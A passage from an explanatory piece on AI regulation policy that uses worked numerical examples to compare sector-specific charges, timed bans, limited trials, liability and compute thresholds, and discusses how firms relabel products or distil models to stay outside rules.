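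Suppose a technology is worth $1 per unit of use and has a 26% chance of doing $4 of damage per unit. There are two periods, and the second counts 90% as much as the first. Without learning, nobody should use it, because the expected loss is 4 cents a unit. But if using it everywhere in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and people can then stop, full use is worth about 63 cents a unit. The expected loss in the first period is 4 cents, followed by a 74% chance of gaining $1 in the second. If people can't stop, the best choice is to use it in just under half of the possible places, which is worth about 12 cents.

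Gans finds that learning by doing favours faster adoption when adoption can be reversed. When it can't, learning makes optimists more cautious and can make mild pessimists bolder. He thinks laboratory tests work well for drugs and physical products, but less well where AI changes how people behave, as in schools or on social media.

Gans's model has one technology and no sectors, but it bears on the order of adoption. A sector where firms can easily switch back and harm would be noticed quickly is a good place to start, even if its δ is not the lowest. If B's firms could return to the old technology at little cost, regulators might learn more from a small early trial in B than from 20 years of waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest experiments in a few sectors as a subject for further work, but a uniform rule would not let regulators choose those sectors.

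Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both by use and by waiting, and assume that the firm may know more than the regulator and gains more from taking risks than society does. The policy with the best guaranteed result is a cap on how far the firm can scale up by each date, which the regulator adjusts as new information arrives. Below the cap the firm pays nothing. A firm that scales up more slowly than the cap allows does so to keep the option of stopping, which society, being more cautious, would also want.

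A timed ban is a cap of this kind, set at zero for one sector until a certain date. Koh and Sanguanmoo's result suggests that the date should move with the evidence, and that a regulator would have no reason to abandon such a cap later. However, in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed its test incidents, they judged that the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development looked premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

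Waiting can also delay learning. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes this point about the pace of AI development: stronger models may make safety research more productive, and lessons from today's models may apply less well to later ones. But society goes unprotected while it waits for better tools.

### If firms and regulators disagree

The formula for the ideal tax assumes that the firm and the government agree on μ, the chance of disaster. Suppose the government thinks it is 20% and the firms think it is 5%. The firms then underestimate even the damage that falls on themselves, and the tax has to make up the difference. In year 0 the tax on B should rise from 1.07 to about 1.26, and the tax on A from 0.18 to 0.50. The tax on A rises more because A's firm bears most of the damage itself.

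A government can't see what a firm believes, and if optimistic firms pay more tax, they will claim to be worried. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that taxes then generally fail to reach the ideal outcome. In their model, a two-stage rule does reach it. If the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator limits the first release to a set number of users, then uses the results to approve a full release or order a withdrawal. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary version of the first stage. If the first release can't be undone, a trial serves no purpose, and the regulator has to either allow the release or forbid it.

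Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, describe a firm that sees no disaster year after year and becomes just hopeful enough to continue, when a regulator with the same information would stop. Under a tax that rises steadily with development, the resulting harm to society can be arbitrarily large. A fixed limit prevents this, which is another reason to prefer a timed ban in sectors where the worst outcome is very bad.

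### If the regulator bans the wrong sector

A timed ban requires less information than a separate tax for each sector. The regulator has to know which sectors are above the line and roughly when L will reach their δ, but not how much each firm bears. Estimating δ is still hard, and misjudging which sector is dangerous causes large losses.

If the regulator in the example bars A until year 40 by mistake and leaves B free, the loss is 3.15, compared with 2.89 under no rule at all. The best single tax gives a loss of 0.21 whichever sector is more harmful, because that tax depends only on the two sectors' average. The regulator would have to be about 96% sure that B was the more harmful sector before a ban on B alone beat the single tax. Combining the ban with a tax set for the other sector lowers the required confidence to about 87%, because the tax also delays B if the regulator has picked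 the wrong sector.

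## Work out what a regulator must know to set different rules

Barring the wrong sector can do more damage than having no rule, so the case for separate rules depends on how well a regulator can estimate harm by sector. The regulator can use rougher estimates than one might expect and doesn't need one for every sector.

### Charge the worst use separately

In the three-use example, a thousand queries do $1 of harm in office drafting, $4 in credit scoring and $9 in clinical triage. A single rate of $3.50 loses $462.50 a day compared with charging each use its correct rate. Suppose the regulator can identify triage but can't tell drafting from credit scoring. Hospitals then pay $9, and the best rate for the other two uses is the weighted average of their harms, (50 × 1 + 30 × 4) / 80, or $2.125. The loss falls to about $84 a day, so adding a second rate recovers 82% of the loss from a single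 rate.

The gain from giving one use its own rate is

gain = ½ × [b × B / (b + B)] × (φ − r)²

where b and φ are that use's demand response and harm, B is the demand response of all the other uses together, and r is the best rate for those others. The last term is squared, so the gain depends mostly on how far the use is from the rest.

| Use with its own rate | Rate for the other two | Gain a day | Share of the $462.50 |
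|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical triage | $2.125 | $378 | 82% |
| Office drafting | $6.00 | $312.50 | 68% |
| Credit scoring | $3.29 | $5 | 1% |

Giving the safest use its own low rate does nearly as well as giving the most dangerous one its own rate. Knowing the exact harm from credit scoring would barely improve the rules, because that harm is close to the average. A government that can fund a study of only one sector should therefore look for the one whose harm is furthest from the average, which may not be the sector with the most AI or the most complaints.

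### How wrong the estimates can be

So far the regulator has known every harm exactly. Now suppose each estimate is off by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. If the regulator charges each use its own estimate, the average squared gap between charge and harm is σ². The demand responses add up to 100, so the expected loss is ½ × 100 × σ² = 50σ².

A single rate averages the same estimates, and some of the errors cancel. The fraction of σ² that survives is (50² + 30² + 20²) / 100², or 0.38, so the expected loss is 462.5 + 19σ². Three rates beat one when

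50σ² < 462.5 + 19σ²

which means σ must be below about $3.9. That is a generous limit, since it exceeds the average harm of $3.50. But two rates are better than either over a wide middle range. With triage separate, the expected loss is about 84 + 31σ², which beats three rates once σ passes $2.1 and beats a single rate until σ reaches about $5.6.

| Typical error (σ) | One rate | Two rates | Three rates | Three rates, moved towards the average |
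|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $462.50 | $84 | $0 | $0 |
| $1 | $482 | $116 | $50 | $48 |
| $2 | $539 | $209 | $200 | $174 |
| $4 | $767 | $584 | $800 | $543 |
| $6 | $1,147 | $1,209 | $1,800 | $1,011 |

The last column shows a fix that statisticians call shrinkage. A use that looks unusually harmful probably is harmful, but it may also look that way because its error happened to be high. So the regulator should take the weighted average of the estimates and move each one part of the way towards it. The share of the original gap to keep is

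w = V / (V + 0.62σ²)

where V is the variance of the true harms, 9.25 in the example, and 0.62 is the part of the error that doesn't carry over into the average. With σ at $4, w is 0.48.

Suppose the estimates are $3 for drafting, $2 for credit scoring and $14 for triage, with a weighted average of $4.90. Keeping 48% of each estimate's gap from that average gives charges of about $3.98, $3.50 and $9.29, which lose $227 a day. The raw estimates would lose $410, and a single rate of $4.90 would lose about $560. These particular errors make the method look better than it is, but the table averages over all possible errors, and in every row the adjusted rates do at least as well as the others.

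The best w is close to 1 when the estimates are accurate, which keeps the rates almost fully separate, and close to 0 when they are very inaccurate, which makes the rates nearly equal. A regulator who sets w properly therefore never expects to do worse with separate rates than with a single rate. The regulator won't know V or σ exactly, but a single rate does better only if w is more than about twice its best value. If all the estimates share an error, perhaps because the regulator has put the wrong dollar value on a death, the expected loss rises by the same amount under one, two or three rates, so their ranking doesn't change.

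Other costs remain, including data. Setting a separate rate for triage is worth $378 a day. Then separating credit scoring from drafting adds at most $84 a day, and only $9 if σ is $2. A bigger market raises both sums in the same proportion, so the third rate is much harder to justify than the second at any market size.

Lobbying for exceptions may cost more. If hospitals persuade the regulator that triage belongs with office work, their charge drops from $9 to $2.125 and they gain about $1,300 a day. Society loses $473 a day, so hospitals have nearly three times as much at stake as the public. The total loss would then be $557 a day, more than under the uniform rate. Counting only the loss from wrong rates, the two-rate scheme is still better unless hospitals win more than 80% of the time. If the campaign also costs $250 a day in lawyers and consultants, that threshold falls to 27%.

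Guerreiro and colleagues list regulatory capture, the risk that firms sway the rules in their own favor, among the broader problems of regulating AI. Firms lobby over uniform rates as well as sector-specific ones, but under a uniform rate they can't ask to move to a category with a lower rate.

### What the FDA learns about medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with AI for longer than most regulators. The earliest device on its AI list dates from 1995, and the agency authorised ten in the first ten years and 253 in 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The list reached 1,614 entries on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete because it relies on AI-related words in public summaries.

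So the agency has plenty of files, but most contain little about harm to patients. About 96% of the devices in FDA Law Blog's count came through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that this route doesn't require prospective testing on people. The older product may have come through the same route, so the same gap in evidence can carry over from one device to the next. A 2026 article gives the result in its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

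To set a charge for triage, a regulator needs to know the harm per thousand queries, which is roughly the number of wrong answers, times the share that nobody catches, times the damage from each uncaught one. A clearance file may help the regulator estimate the error rate, but the other two figures depend on the hospital, and a maker can get clearance without supplying them.

Recalls give regulators some information after a device is authorised. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled, at a median of 1.2 years after authorisation. Only 13 of the 43 had reported a clinical performance study, and two of those studies broke down results by age. A later analysis, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that missing information on clinical studies was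 among the factors most strongly linked to recall risk. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that requiring the studies would give regulators useful information.

The 4.8% recall rate doesn't measure how often devices cause harm. A recall may fix a minor software fault, while a device that misses one tumour in fifty may stay on sale because nobody notices. Recalls can help a regulator see which kinds of device need attention, but not decide whether to charge triage $9 or $5.

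General-purpose chatbots are a larger gap. As of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. People can still ask chatbots about their symptoms. FDA rules depend mainly on what the maker intends a product to do, so a developer that doesn't market its assistant for diagnosis generally stays outside them. The agency then receives no application and none of the injury reports that device makers must file.

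Around three-quarters of the AI devices the FDA does see are for radiology. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a July 2026 study that found few devices in many specialties that account for much of American medical care. The FDA therefore knows most about software that reads scans, and much less about medical AI where somebody types a question and acts on the answer.

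### What financial and road-safety regulators learn

The UK has tried to regulate AI mainly through its sector regulators. A 2023 government white paper asked each of them to apply the same broad principles in its own field, and in February 2024 the government announced £10 million to build their AI skills. If a specialist costs £100,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 100 specialists for one year across all the regulators. A few months later, a House of Commons committee called the sum clearly insufficient.

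A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of the financial firms surveyed were already using AI. But 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, and about a third of the uses came from outside suppliers. A regulator that learns about AI only by asking firms will miss what the firms don't know.

Credit scoring also has a measurement problem that better surveys wouldn't solve. A regulator can learn a lot about bad loans from banks' good repayment records. But in the example, the external harm comes partly from refusing people who would have repaid, and banks have no repayment records for loans they didn't make. Lenders could measure how often this happens by approving a random sample of borderline applicants, though some of those loans would go bad.

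Harm is easier to see on the road. Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems. But the agency cautions that the reports don't adjust for how far each fleet drives. Ten crashes in one million miles look the same as ten in ten million, although the crash rate is ten times as high. A regulator needs the mileage to calculate a corrective charge.

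The reports also depend on companies to disclose what happened. In 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its first reports of a crash had left out that the car dragged a pedestrian. NHTSA could check those reports against evidence from an accident on a public street, but a wrong triage decision usually leaves less evidence.

These regulators can probably tell that triage is more dangerous than drafting memos, and in the example, most of the gain from separate rules starts with that ranking. They are far from being able to measure each harm to within a few dollars.

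### How well the EU AI Office can evaluate models

The EU AI Office has the reverse problem, because it examines models and sees little of what hospitals or banks do with them. Stan's figure of 36 staff covers only its evaluation unit. In July 2026 a Commission official put the Office's total staff at 145, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for the Office, but that depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

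Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued that the safety and compliance units alone need at least 200 people, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Those units have 72 people. The same article compares the Office's €46.5 million with the £100 million that the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, started with. The Office had no head of AI safety until December 2025, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

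Its expertise has improved since then. Most of the safety unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity, according to a reply to Parliament described in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford.

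The Office also pays for outside help. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender, with separate lots for risks such as cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The research organisation FAR.AI leads a three-year project on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which includes building evaluation tools. The Office can reuse such tools on many models, so the money goes further than if it were spent on hiring evaluators to assess one model at a time.

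Even a well-staffed office would depend on developers for much of its evidence. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers still decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose those choices. Lena proposes a public classification of these choices so that the Office could compare them across developers. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

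These measures would mostly improve estimates of model-level harm. An evaluation can measure how often a model gives dangerous medical advice, but not how many nurses check its answers. One of the Office's new reporting channels could help a little, since it lets companies that build products on a model report suspected breaches by its developer. But a hospital's software supplier will probably notice a missing document sooner than a pattern of harm among patients.

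### Test on a few users first

A regulator can also require a limited release to learn how much harm a tool does before deciding. Suppose a new triage tool is worth $10,000 a month to each of 1,000 hospitals. The regulator thinks it is equally likely to be harmless or to do $30,000 of harm a month to patients at each hospital. A one-month trial in 100 hospitals would show which.

| Policy | Expected result in month 1 | Expected result in month 2 | Total |
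|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid the tool | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Release it everywhere, withdraw it if harmful | −$5 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Test in 100 hospitals, then decide | −$0.5 million | $5 million | $4.5 million |

The trial provides the same information as a full release at a tenth of the cost, and the regulator needs to know much less in advance than it would to set a tax. The trial would still be better than both alternatives if the chance that the tool is harmless were between about 15% and 67%. Above 67%, immediate release is better because the expected harm is smaller than the benefit.

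In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, a smaller trial may also give the answer, with a lower probability. The best number of test users is

n = K × (a × Λ × N / K)^(1/(1 − a))

up to a maximum of K, the number that guarantees an answer. N is the number of eventual users, a (below 1) describes how the chance of an answer grows with the size of the trial, and Λ is the expected later gain per user divided by the expected loss per test user. If the chance that the triage tool is harmless is only 20%, Λ is $2,000 / $14,000, or 0.14. With a at 0.5, the best trial has about 51 hospitals and a 71% chance of giving an answer.

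A tax can't reliably get every developer to test on 51 hospitals, because an optimistic developer would test on more hospitals than a worried one. Under a limit of 51, every developer at least as optimistic as the regulator would choose 51, so the regulator doesn't need to know how optimistic each one is. This assumes that all developers are at least that optimistic and that both sides see the same test results. A developer that picked the test hospitals itself could choose the ones where nurses check everything.

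Regulators already use versions of this. Guerreiro and colleagues say that the FCA introduced controlled trials of new products in 2015, that more than 50 financial regulators have followed, and that NHTSA and Germany's transport ministry run similar programmes for self-driving vehicles.

Trials are poor at finding rare or slow harm. If no patient dies among 30,000, a regulator can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below about one in 10,000. At 10 million patients a year, that could still mean 1,000 deaths. Half of the FDA recalls came more than 1.2 years after authorisation, so a one-year trial might have missed many of the faults behind them. Trials also don't help with a model whose developer has published the weights, because nobody can withdraw it. Nor do they help with an agent that may attack other companies' systems during the test.

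### Make firms pay afterwards

Liability reduces what the regulator must know in advance even further. If whoever uses or supplies an AI tool has to pay for the harm it does, the expected payments per thousand queries are $4 for credit scoring and $9 for triage. Nobody has to estimate these figures beforehand, because courts only have to measure harm that has already happened.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares liability with taxes in a model with two competing technologies that suit different sectors. People discover the harm from each mainly by using it. A tax equal to the expected harm in each sector gives the best result under certain assumptions, but Gans doubts that a government could tax a technology before there is evidence that it does harm. So he assumes that taxes apply only to proven harm, which creates a second-best problem.

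Suppose technology A is worth $20 a unit where it fits best and does $15 of proven harm. Technology B is worth $10 and has a one-in-three chance of doing $15 of harm. Each has an expected net value of $5, so each should serve half of the sectors. A tax of $15 on A leaves its users with $5, but B's users pay nothing and keep $10, so only a third of the sectors choose A. The regulator would do better to tax A at $10, which is less than its harm, to avoid pushing too many sectors into B, whose harm is unproven.

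Liability works better because B's users know they may have to pay later. If they could pay the full $15, they would expect to lose $5 and the sectors would split evenly. But they earn only $10 from B, so they expect to pay a third of that, or $3.33, and 43% of sectors choose A. That is closer to the ideal than the result under the tax. Gans finds that, in his model, liability always does at least as well as the tax, and the tax does at least as well as a ban. He notes that a ban becomes more attractive if the harm exceeds what even an improved technology is worth.

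A firm's inability to pay matters most for the worst accidents. Suppose a triage company with $10 million has a 2% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $2 million a year, but the company expects to pay only $200,000. It won't spend $500,000 a year on a check that would prevent the accident, although the check would save society an expected $2 million a year. Requiring $100 million of insurance would fix this if the insurer charged less to companies that carried out the check. But Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from corporate policies.

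They also explain why liability may fail even when firms can pay. Gans assumes that firms and the government agree on the odds of harm. A developer who thinks the chance of an accident is 0.2% when it is really 2% will expect to pay a tenth as much and take too little care. Victims may also be unable to show which model hurt them, or that any model did. A person whose loan application fails may never learn that software made a mistake. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that liability works well when developers know the risks much better than regulators, roughly agree with them and can be held to account. Otherwise they favour testing and approval, which in their model still works when firms can't pay.

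In the EU, liability is still a weak substitute for regulators' knowledge. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports Voss's complaint that the Commission has neglected AI liability, and that other members of the European Parliament have proposed adding liability provisions to fill gaps in the AI Act. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury and damage to property or personal data, which suits triage, but it doesn't cover the purely financial loss of someone a bank wrongly refuses.

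## Predict how firms will respond to the lines a rule draws

The examples so far assume that firms keep offering the same product, such as a hospital triage tool, after a charge takes effect. But firms can shrink a product, rename it or serve it from another country once they know where a rule applies, so a regulator who has estimated today's harms correctly may still get the wrong result. How firms respond depends on how the rule is structured as well as how strict it is.

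### Rates and notches

A notch is a point where one more unit brings a fixed cost, whereas a rate adds a small cost for each extra unit. Compute thresholds are notches. A model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP does not cross the EU's line, but one more operation would bring the whole set of duties that apply above it.

Suppose a developer counts compute in units of 10^24 FLOP, which puts the line at 10 units, and the gain from one more unit falls by $1 million with each unit it adds. If its most profitable model would take 12 units, stopping at 10 costs it ½ × $1 million × 2², or $2 million. If the duties also cost $2 million, it breaks even. Any developer whose best size is between 10 and 12 units will therefore stop at the line, and nobody will train a model of 11 units. In general, a developer stops at the line if its best size exceeds the line by less than

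√(2F / g)

where F is the fixed cost of crossing and g is how fast the gain from one more unit falls. A rate of $200,000 a unit would instead make every developer train 0.2 units less, and nobody would gather at any particular size.

Gathering just under the line is wasteful because a developer can save much more by staying there than the public does. A developer that would have chosen 11.9 units gives up $1.8 million of profit to stay under the line, and the public gets a model that is 16% smaller and may be no safer. If developers' best sizes are spread evenly, the profit they give up is proportional to F^1.5, so splitting the duties equally between two lines wastes 29% less than attaching them all to one.

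Researchers have measured how carmakers respond to such lines. The US Gas Guzzler Tax, which manufacturers pay on inefficient new cars, is $4,500 for a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon and $5,400 for one rated at 14.4. A smooth schedule with the same overall slope would charge about $90 for that tenth of a mile, not $900. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) counted the taxed models on either side of such lines between 1991 and 2009 and found 150 with ratings ending in .5, the lower-tax side, and 99 ending in .4. If both endings were equally likely, .5 would lead by that much less than once in a thousand times.

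We can tell the tax caused the gap because untaxed vehicles, both exempt light trucks and passenger cars too efficient to owe the tax, did not cluster at .5. Among taxed cars, those with higher sales were more likely to be on the lower-tax side, which makes sense if redesigning a model costs the same however many the firm sells. The exceptions were mostly ultra-luxury cars, whose buyers probably don't notice a few hundred dollars.

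Manufacturers can gain a tenth of a mile per gallon with low-friction lubricants, a reprogrammed engine or panels under the car. Some manual cars force the driver to shift from first gear to fourth at certain speeds, reportedly to reduce the tax, and drivers can buy kits that claim to disable the feature. If a kit works, the car keeps its rating but loses the fuel saving. Sallee and Slemrod conclude that this kind of local adjustment left society worse off, but they acknowledge that notches are easy to administer and understand.

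### Staying under a compute line

A developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP won't cut it to a tenth of that size to avoid safety duties. Firms whose plans end just above the line are more likely to move below it. Some may only need to switch estimation methods, since the two standard ways of estimating compute can put the same model on different sides of the line. A chart like Sallee and Slemrod's would show how common it is for firms to end up just below the line, but many developers don't publish their training compute.

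The European Commission can apply the duties to models below the line, which weakens the incentive to stop there. If a developer that stops at the line still has a 40% chance of facing the duties, stopping saves only 60% of F on average. In the example, the range of sizes that developers would cut back to the line then shrinks from 2 units to about 1.5.

Distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a bigger problem for a compute threshold. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training several small models on about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model, R1. One of them, about a twentieth of R1's size, solved 73% of the problems on an American school mathematics contest, compared with 80% for R1. The same small model scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and reward, without R1's answers. These scores cover only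 mathematics, and a student may copy a narrow skill much better than general ability.

Copying uses very little compute. Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion parameters writes 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each. At two operations per parameter for each token, that takes 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about a three-thousandth of the EU threshold. Counting this compute toward the student model's total would therefore change almost nothing. A rule could instead cover any student whose teacher was over the threshold, but outsiders can't easily prove whose answers a model learned from.

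Models with published weights also catch up by ordinary means. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. If a follower can reach the same dangerous ability from below the line, duties on the leader protect people only until the follower catches up. Duties that cost $6 million and prevent $2 million of harm a month break even at a lag of three months. They are worth more if people use the time to improve their defences, and less if the leader's published answers help the follower to catch up.

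A developer can also stay under the line by training a smaller model and using more computing for each answer. Unlike the cost of training, the cost of that extra computing grows with use. If staying under the line saves $2 million a year and matching the larger model costs an extra half a cent per question, the swap saves money only below 400 million questions a year. Popular models will therefore tend to cross the line and take on the duties, while specialised ones may stay under it. Leaving specialised models outside the rule matters less for harm that grows with use than for harm that a single thief or attacker could cause by misusing a model.

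### Describing a product out of a sector rule

Sector rules draw lines too, and a firm may be able to cross them by describing its product differently or redesigning it slightly. Sallee and Slemrod retell two examples from car taxes. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats. Indonesia's lower tax on motorcycles led to a motorcycle with three wheels and benches for up to eight passengers.

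Under the EU AI Act, a system's risk category depends largely on its intended purpose, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. This gives a firm a reason to advertise a hiring tool as a "document assistant". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address this. A general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote those uses. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

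If the developer does clearly exclude medical use but a hospital buys the chatbot anyway and uses it to sort patients, Article 25 of the Act puts the provider's duties on whoever changed the purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that the user decides the specific use of such a system and so may have to meet those duties. This keeps the regulatory burden on the harmful use, but the hospital knows much less about the model than its developer does. The Act places no such duties on patients who ask the same chatbot about chest pain at home, because it excludes private use.

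A system built for a listed use can still escape the high-risk category if it does a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past human decisions, or prepares for a later assessment. The provider decides whether its system qualifies. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) gives software that organises the information in CVs as an example of an exempt system. Having a human make the final decision isn't enough by itself to exempt a system, and the guidelines treat several linked systems as one, so a firm can't split a hiring tool into harmless-looking parts.

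A study for the Commission estimated that compliance would cost a 50-person firm with one product €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. If the fine for a false claim were €3 million, wrongly claiming the exemption would save the firm money on average whenever its chance of being caught was below 7% to 11%. The Commission proposed to stop registering these claims, but according to the law firm Cooley, EU legislators rejected this and kept a simplified registration. Inspectors will therefore have a register to check, but it won't include firms that describe their products as unrelated to any listed use.

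These duties don't apply until December 2027 for most listed uses, so there is no record of what firms do under them. For *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe used a language model and legal reviewers to try to classify 628 German AI start-ups from their public descriptions, but could not place 69 of them.

| Category | Start-ups | Share of those classified |
|---|---|---|
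| High-risk | 142 | 25.4% |
| Transparency duties only | 147 | 26.3% |
| Low-risk | 270 | 48.3% |

In 2021 the Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. Comparing the researchers' figure with that estimate is a little unfair, because they gave each start-up the category of its riskiest product and ignored the exemption. The exemption would have to remove about 41% of the high-risk start-ups to bring their figure down to 15%. It could remove that many, so the size of the EU's most heavily regulated category depends a great deal on firms' claims about themselves.

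Many products fall close to a line without any firm intending it. Software that predicts when factory machines will fail may be low-risk, while the same software on wind turbines may be high-risk because the turbines are critical infrastructure. A shift planner that uses expected customer numbers may be low-risk, but one that uses employees' characteristics may not be. A firm that drops the employee data to avoid the duties on high-risk systems has made its product safer, as the rule intends. Relabelling is harmful when a firm changes only the product's description.

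Honest mistakes are probably common too. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave an online classification tool to staff at a large industrial company. Of the 67 who used it alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, most often about whether other EU product laws required an outside assessment. In an earlier round with 11 people, only half of those who responded felt confident classifying a system with the tool. Participants in both rounds had expert-written explanations, which most small firms won't have.

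### Choosing what to measure

Avoidance is easier for some bases (the quantities that a charge or duty depends on) than for others.

| Base | How an outsider can check it | A cheap way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip and cloud records, even before release | Distil a stronger model |
| Computing at the time of use | Data-centre records | Run the model abroad |
| Tokens sold | Customers' bills | Run an open model in-house |
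| Revenue | Audited accounts | Bundle AI into another product |
| Use | Inspections of customers | Describe the use differently |

In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale, which the cloud companies that run the models would audit. They prefer it to a tax on FLOP at the time of use, partly because efficiency gains shrink the FLOP tax base. If a developer halves the computing needed to produce 1,000 tokens, a FLOP tax falls by half although the output hasn't changed. The same reasoning applies to external harm, since bad medical advice does just as much damage when it takes less computing to produce.

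Tokens are hard to count consistently. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and token counts also vary by language. Reasoning models also produce hidden tokens that an auditor can't see, and a company could bill customers for one number and report a lower one to the tax office. Irwin and colleagues suggest charging a standard amount for each type of model when a company's count can't be trusted. They rate the token tax highly for auditability but concede that, for now, auditors would need full access to the models, because methods that need less access are still unsolved problems. When a company runs an open model on its own chips, there is no seller to audit.

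The proposal also exempts sales from one business to another. That suits a tax meant to raise revenue, but a corrective tax with the same exemption would not cover AI sold to hospitals and banks, but would still tax people who use a chatbot to write birthday messages.

Revenue is easy to audit, but it is hard to tell how much of it comes from AI when a company adds an AI assistant to office software and raises the price of the whole package. Faivre and Cen raise a similar question about electricity, asking whether power used to produce search results counts as AI-related if the results later help to train a model. Of these bases, only use distinguishes triage from drafting, so the others can support a uniform rule but not a sector-specific one.

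### Movement across borders

A border is also a notch, because the rules change at a single point. Suppose a government charges $3.50 per thousand queries on data centres within its territory, and running them abroad costs an extra 20 cents per thousand. Firms will move the queries abroad, which won't reduce the harm. If the charge instead depends on where the customer is, moving the servers doesn't avoid it. Irwin and colleagues argue for collecting a token tax at the point of use for this reason, and because it would give revenue to countries without AI companies of their own.

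The EU AI Act similarly covers systems sold in the EU or whose output people use there, so a developer can't avoid it by training in another country. The developer can stop selling in the EU, but then Europeans lose the benefits of the model and still face much of the model-level harm, since someone could use a stolen copy to attack a Dutch company from anywhere. No rule based on market access solves this, which is one reason for governments to agree on containment and security.

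Other governments may also retaliate. Irwin and colleagues point out that the United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, and they suggest that groups of countries act together. Sector rules are probably less exposed, because hospitals and banks can't easily move and the rules apply to whoever supplies them.

### When a leaky uniform rule is better

In the three-use example, the daily loss compared with ideal charges is $462.50 under a uniform charge of $3.50 and $1,075 with no charge. If a share u of all use escapes the uniform charge, perhaps because it relies on distilled models below the line, the daily loss rises to 462.5 + 612.5u dollars.

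Now suppose that sector regulators charge $4 for credit scoring and $9 for triage, and nothing for office drafting, but that a share s of the credit scoring and triage passes as office work. The loss is 25 + 1,050s. The uniform charge is therefore better when

s > 0.42 + 0.58u

If nothing escapes the uniform charge, it does better than the sector-specific rule once more than 42% of the regulated use passes as something else. If a quarter escapes the charge, that threshold rises to 56%. Use that avoids both rules, such as people asking a foreign chatbot that neither regulator can reach, doesn't affect the comparison because it adds the same loss under each.

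A regulator can limit the damage from relabelling by also charging office use, since the relabelled triage then pays something. The best charge on office use rises with the share that passes as office work:

| Share relabelled (s) | Loss with no charge on office use | Best charge on office use | Loss with that charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $25 | $1.00 | $0 |
| 20% | $235 | $1.83 | $134 |
| 40% | $445 | $2.43 | $239 |
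| 60% | $655 | $2.88 | $324 |
| 80% | $865 | $3.22 | $398 |

With the extra charge, the loss stays below the uniform rule's $462.50 even if 80% is relabelled. The charge also narrows the gap that makes relabelling attractive. The table leaves out what firms spend on lawyers and redesign to pass as office work, and what regulators spend to catch them.

Hospitals and banks seem unlikely to have a relabelling share above 42%, because they already have inspectors and could take on a provider's duties themselves. When people ask a general chatbot about their symptoms or debts, nearly all of that use may fall outside any sector rule, and a uniform duty on the developer may be the only duty that covers it.

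## Count the cost of overlapping rules

Hospitals and banks already have regulators, so adding a general AI law may make firms do the same compliance work twice. Having both can still be worthwhile, because each may prevent harm that the other misses. The main evidence on the cost of combining them comes from the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, which haven't taken effect yet, so the cost estimates are all forecasts.

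### Two annexes

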